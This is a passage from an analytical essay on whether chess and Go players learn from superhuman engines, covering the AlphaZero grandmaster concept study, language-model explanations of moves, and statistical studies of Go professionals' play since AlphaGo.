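Even so, a layer has 16,384 activations, and a few dozen inequalities on that many weights nearly always have a solution, whether or not the plan rests on an idea that applies elsewhere. The method therefore depends heavily on how it filters the candidate concepts.

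### What passes the filters

The team looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late. They compared two versions of the program 75 rating points apart and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

Next they tested whether a weaker network could learn each candidate. For each one they collected prototypes, positions where the same weights separate AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. Control students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of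 self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The last filter tested novelty. The team found the main directions that activations take in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in human games, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error no matter how many directions the team used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

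Some players may already know an idea that passes the novelty filter. The filter measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, so an idea that appears in books but rarely in games could pass. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, which gives AlphaZero's directions an advantage.

### Four grandmasters and three phases

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. Kramnik had co-written earlier AlphaZero papers. The published results don't show which player got which score.

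Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they chose a move in each position and wrote down their thoughts. In phase 2, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives, but no verbal explanation or label for the concept. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

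| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players praised ideas as "clever" and "something new", but also called them "not natural". Even after seeing one solution, a player described it as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

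### A queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which follows standard advice by bringing the bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, attacking Black's knight on f6. Black drives the bishop away with the pawn move 9...h6, and it retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, so the position is the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

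AlphaZero's line shows why the pawn matters. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black's other knight then jumps from f6 to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop on g7. This would normally be a trap, but here White takes the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and recaptures with the bishop from e3.

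White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, a loss of 2 points on the textbook scale and 2.1 by AlphaZero's average values, with no forced way to win the material back. In return, White's bishop has a clear diagonal from d4 to the squares next to Black's king, and Black no longer has the bishop that could oppose it. White's h-pawn has also moved to the g-file, so a rook can attack the weakened pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues judge White to be better, but say that White would be lost if Black's pawn were still on h7.

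The line breaks the rule against trading a queen for lesser pieces, but provoking a pawn weakness is a standard idea, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Players would be unfamiliar with the idea that such a small weakness can compensate for giving up a queen.

A second puzzle on the same concept is more about space. White's king stands on b1, and AlphaZero's quiet move 21.Qd2 prepares to push the pawn in front of it to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. In the main line, White gives up three pawns and later captures on d5 with a knight that a pawn can retake, to open lines on the side where its own king stands. Players normally keep the pawns in front of their king at home. The grandmaster missed both ideas in phase 1 and went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept.

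Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They drew a graph linking the concept to known ones, which connected it with space and with recapturing material. If the graph used Stockfish's space term, which counts squares only on the four central files, we can learn little from this connection about a pawn on b4.

In another example, White's queen and rooks face a weakened king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other wing. This takes several moves and relieves the pressure on the king, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

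Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two wings. But the puzzles given to the grandmasters come from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so they can't show how it values material in ordinary positions.

### Learning a concept or learning the test

Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the smallest possible standard error is about 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but 5 of the 11 extra puzzles came from the player who had started with none. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of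 39, a rise that luck could produce fairly easily.

The study's lack of a control group matters more than its small sample. After phase 2, each player had seen 12 or 16 of AlphaZero's answers and knew that the natural move was often wrong and that the right one might be a strange quiet move. Knowing that would help with any puzzle from the same source, even if the player had not grasped the concept behind it.

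Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that such priming should affect top players less than weaker ones, because top players routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That is reasonable, but three of the four grandmasters solved a third of the puzzles or fewer in phase 1, so a hint could still have helped them a lot.

The experiment with the student networks had a control group that trained on unrelated AlphaZero positions. Its results give a reason to want a control in the grandmaster study too. Training on a concept's prototypes also improved the student networks on random positions, so the prototypes taught something broader than the concept, and the same could be true of people. Because each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could have added some puzzles from another player's concepts to phase 3. Equal gains on studied and unstudied concepts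 would have suggested that the improvement came from general practice.

The Lichess post raises a different doubt, arguing that people often recognize a familiar idea in a position but reject the move because they miss something several moves later. The position after 9.Bg5 fits this explanation well, since a player has to see the queen sacrifice on move 13 to know why the pawn on h6 matters. This may explain the low scores in phase 1 but not the improvement, since people don't become much better at calculating by looking at a dozen solutions.

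*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, 2023), which first presented the work, called it an "important first milestone in advancing the frontier of human knowledge" in its abstract. The 2025 article more fairly says that the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept". It also notes that the players had limited time and couldn't try their own moves against AlphaZero, and that the method misses concepts a weighted sum can't express. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because DeepMind doesn't share AlphaZero's code and the players' individual answers remain private.

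### Asking for reasons in words

The grandmasters had to infer each concept from examples. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tutor that combines AlphaZero with a language model. It would estimate what a player already understands, choose puzzles slightly beyond that, and answer questions. Been Kim also worked on the grandmaster study. Measuring whether the tutor worked would be harder than in that study, because every player would have a different conversation.

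An older approach writes the ideas as logical rules. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) turned seven patterns, including forks and pins, into rules that suggest a move, and tested them on 325,830 positions. When Stockfish evaluated the moves, looking only one half-move ahead, all seven rules did worse than random choice. When an engine that imitates beginners evaluated them, most did better than random. The rules concern immediate threats and have little bearing on strategy, but they show that a rule can be easy to read and still suggest bad moves.

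Press and Golubev, whose failed explanation about a pawn on d6 came up earlier, also built a test to measure such failures. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage and another move loses it. Stockfish 18 continued the game in several ways after each move, until no captures were pending. They then gave a language model four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one, and asked it to write a motif, a short program that returns true for the first group and false for the second.

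The researchers tested each motif on 24 new positions. Eight followed the good move, eight followed the weaker one, and eight were near misses, in which the side with the advantage played the good move but later made a mistake. The motif's score is the lowest of its three success rates. One motif from the model Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. All eight near misses also met this condition, so the motif scored zero.

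Their method, BinProp, has the model build a stock of general motifs before explaining any move. Over 100 rounds, the model proposes motifs and a program checks them on the 200,000 Lichess positions described earlier. The program keeps a motif that is true at least one percentage point more often in winning positions than in losing ones, unless it largely duplicates a better motif. To explain a move, BinProp picks up to three motifs that fit the eight example positions and separate winning from losing positions well in general. A language model then describes them in plain English, and a script checks claims such as where the pieces stand.

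| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
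| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |

BinProp raised the average chess score from 7.9% to 23.5%. The score can be used to rank methods, but it isn't the percentage of explanations that are correct. A program that answered true or false at random would score about 35%, more than any figure in the table. This is because the score is the lowest of three results, and when each averages 4 out of 8, the lowest is usually around 3. Real motifs do worse than random guessing because the positions in a group resemble one another, so a motif that fails on one near miss often fails on all eight and scores zero.

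Two other checks suggest that the score measures something useful. When the researchers combined sets of motifs into a simple evaluation formula, sets with higher scores were better at picking Stockfish's preferred continuation. Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations and chose BinProp's in 60% of 232 answers, with a margin of error from 48% to 71%. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time.

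### Old ideas in the new explanations

Most of the motifs BinProp found are ideas a chess teacher would recognise. In Opus 5's list, being at least a pawn ahead best separates winning from losing positions, and is 48 percentage points more common in the winning ones. Next, with a difference of 35 points, is a general lead in mobility, space, pawn structure and similar features without a material deficit. The difference is 10 points for a space advantage from pawns on the fourth rank or beyond. Fable 5 has a motif for compensation, in which a side that is level or slightly behind in material has something concrete in return, such as a fork or an exposed enemy king, but the difference is only 4 points.

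The gap depends on how often a pattern occurs as well as how much it helps, so compensation can be valuable even if the gap is small. A rare feature that nearly always wins would still have a small gap. Most of the positional motifs also require roughly level material, so a player can learn little from them about when to give material up.

In the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues could look for ideas outside the human vocabulary but had no reliable way to say what they found. BinProp produces explanations that people can read and test, but its motifs come from language models that learned chess from human writing. Press and Golubev don't claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning, and the motifs don't use anything from inside an engine's network. For comparison, they tested an earlier method that bases its commentary on probes for 21 human concepts in Leela. With Fable 5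 writing the commentary, that method scored 5.1%, against 29.6% for BinProp.

For Go, the researchers took positions from games between strong players and evaluated them with KataGo. When asked directly, the models again tended to describe particular spots, such as three black stones on a fixed stretch of the board. With BinProp they found motifs that apply anywhere. One from Kimi-K3 estimates territory from how many stones of each colour are nearby, and one from Opus 5 combines local influence at two scales. Others compare how many of each side's stones belong to groups that are close to capture. These are rough versions of the territory, influence and group safety that Go players already weigh.

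Press and Golubev also applied BinProp to move 37. They played out eight half-moves after AlphaGo's shoulder hit and after each of KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, and found three existing motifs that held only after the shoulder hit. These motifs are weak support for any explanation of the move, because the models' lists contain up to 35 motifs each and a few would probably fit a single move by chance. The researchers don't report testing the three on other continuations.

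## How far professionals changed their play

A test of four grandmasters on a dozen or so puzzles each can show little about what experts learn from engines over years. Go provides far more evidence, because its professionals have trained with engines since about 2017 and databases record the moves of nearly all their important games.

Game records show whether players took up a move, such as the early 3-3 invasion, but not why. Researchers can also have an engine grade the moves, but a better grade only means that players came closer to that engine's choices. Only the players can say how they weigh territory against influence, but they may misremember how they used to think, and they rarely have figures to support their accounts.

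### Grading seventy years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, took 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they had KataGo choose its own move, using 10,000 simulations. They then compared the player's chance of winning after KataGo's move with the chance after the move actually played, both as KataGo estimated them. Their Decision Quality Index is

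100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move)

A player who chooses a move worth 52% where KataGo's choice is worth 55% scores 97.

After adjustment for who was playing, the scores hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance for a typical move. In KataGo's figures for the invasion on the second move, 0.6 points of territory correspond to 4.4 percentage points of winning chance. At that rate, professionals now lose about a twelfth of a point of territory less per move than they used to, or two to three points less over their first 30 moves. The rate changes as the game goes on, so this is only an order of magnitude.

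The index treats KataGo's evaluation as correct, so it would rise even if KataGo overrated corners and professionals copied the error. A cheating case shows that a high grade need not reflect what the player knows. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an engine during an online tournament match and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, graded the first 50 moves of every match in that player's career. The player lost an average of 1.02 percentage points of winning chance per move in the match with the engine and 2.35 in the other 51 matches.

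### Watching an engine and owning one

The same 2020 paper, which is mainly about how professionals learned, uses Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to evaluate 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. In the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the average loss per move barely fell. It fell clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and other engines and study tools followed.

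The researchers attribute the improvement to the open engines showing their "reasoning processes", whereas AlphaGo's published games showed only its actions. That description seems generous, because the engines show the winning chance after each candidate move and the likely continuation but give no reasons in words. Players could also enter their own positions and try as many alternatives as they liked, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with AlphaGo. Practice with a stronger partner might explain the improvement just as well as insight into its reasoning.

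The researchers have some evidence against another possible explanation, that players did learn from AlphaGo's games but needed a year or two to absorb them. Professionals who were doing military service when the engines became available, and so couldn't study with them, did not improve. They presumably also trained and competed less, so lack of access to engines may not be the only reason. Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, is an exception to the slow start. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* repeats his account that the games made him see Go "completely differently" and that his ranking then rose sharply. But he had played the program himself, which very few professionals had.

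In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared groups of players to separate the effect of engines from any general improvement in professional play. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when an update made the earlier program Leela at least as strong as the best humans, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less.

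Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, whose country had shown much less interest in AlphaGo. Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The groups had been at similar levels before 2017, so a general rise in standards can't easily explain the gaps. Most of the gain came from avoiding errors. Moves that lost ten points or more became rarer, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 4 to 7 points.

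The two studies agree better than their turning points, eight months apart, suggest. In the study by Choi and colleagues, quality rose gradually after February 2017, by about 0.12 points a quarter. Two or three quarters of improvement at that rate would hardly show in the Korean data, which cover March 2016 to October 2017 and come mostly from before February 2017.

In the Korean data, the improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, professionals lost as much per move after the open engines became available as before.

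This finding bears most on territory and influence. A wall built in the opening proves useful or not in the middle game, when its owner uses it to attack or the opponent reduces it. If professionals had learned from engines what walls are worth in general, one might expect their middle-game moves to improve too. But the middle game also depends heavily on reading out fights, and calculation errors could hide a modest gain in judgement. The data end in early 2020, when players had used open engines for little more than two years.

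### Memory or understanding

Professionals could raise their grades by memorizing engine openings, without changing how they judge a position. Shin and colleagues tested for this in 2023, partly by finding the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60 to get a Novelty Index, so a game whose first new move is move 10 scores 50. The index had drifted down for decades as the database filled up, but it jumped after 2016 and 2017.

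They then fitted a model of move quality with separate effects for the period, for new moves and for the combination of the two. The scores below are sums of the model's coefficients, with an ordinary move played before the engines set to zero.

| | Ordinary move | First new move of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman engines | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by 1.11 and ordinary ones by 0.60. Scientific American reported that new moves contributed more to quality than known ones after 2017, but by these figures a new move was still slightly worse on average. The gap had been much larger before. Each game also has only one new move among the 60 that the researchers analysed, so new moves account for about 3% of the total improvement. The phrase "by increasing novelty" in the paper's title is therefore a stronger claim than the model supports. Novelty and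 quality rose at the same time, and the researchers leave open whether one caused the other.

Their tests of memorisation are more informative, although each has a gap:

- About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's first choice. The other 60% improved too. But a player who had memorised a different engine's move, or KataGo's second choice, would be among the 60%.
- Quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, although 99% of games had left all precedent by move 21. But the whole board can be new while one corner follows a memorised sequence.
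- Players also replied better when an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices. But they can prepare for the commonest departures.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, as if those games had come before 2016. The jump in novelty remained. But this is equivalent to only 10,000 openings of 60 moves, and professionals have had far more engine play than that to study.

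Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation, and the tests don't support a much stronger claim. The corner problem in the second test is real. In July 2026, Korean reporters watched a professional follow an engine's corner sequence for more than 50 moves without error.

### Fewer ways to play a corner

Grades don't show which moves changed. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted corner patterns instead, a measure closer to joseki. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board and found 80,952 patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021.

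After engines arrived, the five patterns that had dominated quickly became rare. Four of the five most common patterns afterwards had hardly existed before, and the most popular went from almost never being played to making up 18.7% of all patterns. An engine also rated the new patterns as fairer to both sides, though this result again relies on an engine's evaluation.

Professionals replaced much of their corner play within a few years. The counts alone don't show whether they came to favor the corner or the wall, because the measure doesn't sort patterns by which player gets each. It would also miss a switch from the textbook 3-3 invasion to AlphaGo's version. The two share their first eight moves, counting the 4-4 stone as the first, and differ only when AlphaGo leaves out the exchanges that strengthen the wall. Players may also have copied some patterns directly from AlphaGo, since its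 60 online games as Master appeared just before Leela's update in February 2017 and its self-play games soon after.

The study's other main result concerns variety. For about 15 years the four commonest patterns had together made up 8% to 13% of the total, and they rose to 37%. The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for the concentration of markets. It adds up the squares of the shares:

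H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Since H is 1/n when n patterns are equally common, professional corner play went from being as varied as 200 equally common patterns to only 20.

The strongest players converged most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals started and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth started. The researchers think stronger players are better able to work out why an engine's move is good and how to continue after it. If players were copying without understanding, weaker players would be expected to converge more, since anyone can copy. But top players also have more to gain from preparation, and the adoption figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Professionals now play these patterns faster and use the saved time later in the game, when preparation no longer helps.

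Engines have made corner patterns in Go openings largely alike. But players can combine the same few corners in many ways, so new whole-board sequences can appear earlier in a game. This would reconcile the loss of variety in corners with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found.

Hong Soon-man of Yonsei University measured the novelty of Go games since the 1960s on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a ten-year retrospective in the Korean daily 동아일보, *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’…바둑계서 찾은 “AI는 못하고 인간만 할 수 있는 것은?* (2026). Novelty rose from a little over 0.3 in 2015 to nearly 0.6 after AlphaGo, but variety fell again from about 2019, when professionals began to study seriously with KataGo. The engines may have first loosened professionals' habits and later created new ones.

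In the same article, Kim Ji-seok, a Korean professional with more than 1,000 wins, rejects the complaint. He says players always copied the leading professionals' openings and now copy engines instead, which offer a wider range of ideas. He may be right about the range, but the corner counts show that professionals use a narrow part of it.

Professionals may converge on the same openings because the best-known sequences are the safest to prepare, and because a rival who has studied an unusual choice more deeply can punish it. The engines' evaluations don't require this convergence. KataGo rates a first move in the centre only one point worse than the best move, and a professional can easily win after playing it.

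### What professionals say ten years on

In a 2026 retrospective for the anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, 동아일보 reported that graphics cards had replaced the shelves of game records and joseki books at the Korea Baduk Association. A national team coach said the players now study mostly games between engines because the quality is much higher.

Another newspaper, 세계일보, reports that professionals have all but discarded the old joseki and that openings from engines are the new mainstream. The pattern counts agree with this, which makes it more credible than most testimony. The newspaper also reports that people still can't explain many of the engines' moves. It describes a loss for players too, as group study has faded and a long-standing research circle of professionals no longer has a basis for its activities. A contributor to the online discussion *how go players disempower themselves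 to ai* similarly complains that amateurs turn to an engine that can't talk with them and lose the exchange with other players.

An official of the association told 세계일보 that professional games now have more fighting in the centre. The official said that engines plan the board so precisely that people can't follow them all the way, and that a fight in the centre often breaks out when a player leaves the engine's sequence. On this account, professionals fight there more because their preparation has run out, not because they have come to value the centre more. This fits the Korean grades, in which the improvement stops after about 50 moves. However, it is one official's explanation, without a count of central fights before and after.

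Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, gave the clearest account of a personal change at an event with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in April 2026. 아시아투데이 quotes him as saying that he used to have a fighting style but tried to become more like the engines after seeing how they play purely to win. He also warned against giving up one's own style to resemble them. He described a change in fighting and efficiency, and did not say that he used to overvalue walls or undervalue corners.

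Shin Jin-seo matches an engine's first choice on 37.5% of his moves, the highest rate among active players, according to Korean Baduk League figures repeated by the website Live in the Future. The average for professionals is 28.5%. Many of his other moves are probably almost as strong as the engine's choice, since several moves are often about equally good.

Asked to compare himself with Shin Jin-seo, Lee Sedol called the difference "heaven and earth" (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Lee, a former champion, may have been modest, but his judgement at least doesn't depend on an engine's grading.

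### Two stones against KataGo

No evaluation function decides the result of a game against an engine. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. By KataGo's estimate, this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start. The opening table given earlier leads to the same figure. A two-stone start is like a game in which White passes on its first turn and receives no komi, so Black's lead is the sum of the first move, worth about 6.4 points on the board, and the pass, worth about 12.1.

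In his match against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a strong home set-up, and searched about 26,000 variations per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

| Date | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Moves |
|---|---|---|
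| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin Jin-seo won his match against KataGo 2–1. In the first game, his winning chance was above 99% before he made a serious mistake in the lower right corner, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

Before the match, many experts said that one win would be a success, and some analysts thought that even six stones might be necessary. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Park Jung-sang, a professional and commentator, as saying that without ten years of learning from engines, even three stones would have been difficult. Nobody can test this claim, because no professional of 2016 played today's KataGo.

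Three games is also a small sample, since a player with only a 30% chance in each game would still win at least two of three about 22% of the time. Shin Jin-seo said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He also thought KataGo's weakness was being too perfect, because it takes no desperate risks when it is behind. If so, the match result may slightly overstate his strength. In chess, Leela won far more games from a queen down once its search allowed for an opponent's mistakes, and a KataGo adapted in the same way might catch up with a human opponent more easily.

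The games don't offer a simple lesson about territory. Before the match, Shin Jin-seo said he would avoid fights and win on territory. In the second game, KataGo began one of the long corner sequences that engines introduced, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board. But when a fight started in the centre, he abandoned his plan and cut a large white group in two with his 102nd move, after checking that he had enough time to calculate.

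In the third game, by contrast, Shin Jin-seo left his preparation early. KataGo opened at a 3-4 point, and Shin spent nearly two and a half minutes choosing a reply he had not studied. 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* quotes him as saying he was happy with the opening that followed because he had enough secure territory and was also thick. By about move 80 he had a large black framework from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory.

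A player whose style is supposed to resemble an engine's thus won with thickness and a central framework. The win is weak evidence of how he values them in an ordinary game, because the handicap changes what a good plan is. A player 18 points ahead does well to simplify the game, even if that gives up a little of the lead. He said that he couldn't expect to win an even game against an engine by holding on, and would have to return to his fighting style.

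### Elite chess is harder to judge

The studies of human chess games described earlier can't show whether top players changed their play after AlphaZero. Kaufman's study dates from 1999 and Medvedev's from 2015, and Pav used Lichess games from 2013 and 2014. Tang and colleagues used grandmaster games from 2023 to train a network to value pieces, but didn't compare them with older games.

The remarks by Kasparov, Benjamin, Sadler and Regan are testimony, mostly about AlphaZero's play and its human precedents. They don't establish that grandmasters now advance their rook's pawns further, or give up pawns and exchanges more often. Some grandmasters did improve at AlphaZero's puzzles, but that doesn't show that their tournament play changed.

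Grandmasters had also prepared with stronger-than-human engines for years when DeepMind published AlphaZero's games, whereas the best Go programs before AlphaGo were far below professional strength. The comparison by Choi and colleagues rates those programs under 2,000 and the best people at about 3,800. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997. Grandmasters were therefore moving from one kind of engine to another, and in 2020 Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation too. A change in elite play after 2018 could come from AlphaZero's games, Leela, the new Stockfish, or a fashion that had begun earlier. Carlsen attacked Ivanchuk with the h-pawn in 2007, so a similar game from later in his career wouldn't prove that self-taught engines had influenced him.

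A useful count would compare games between players of similar rating from several years before and after 2018. It could record how often players push a rook's pawn to the fifth rank or beyond while the queens are still on the board. For exchange sacrifices, it could use Kaufman's rule that an imbalance must last three full moves, but it would then have to separate deliberate sacrifices from blunders. It would also need to control for openings, since a change of opening can lead to more rook's-pawn advances even if players judge them the same way.

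Fitting piece values to the two sets of games would be quicker but could mislead, because better-timed sacrifices alone would lower the fitted value of the exchange.
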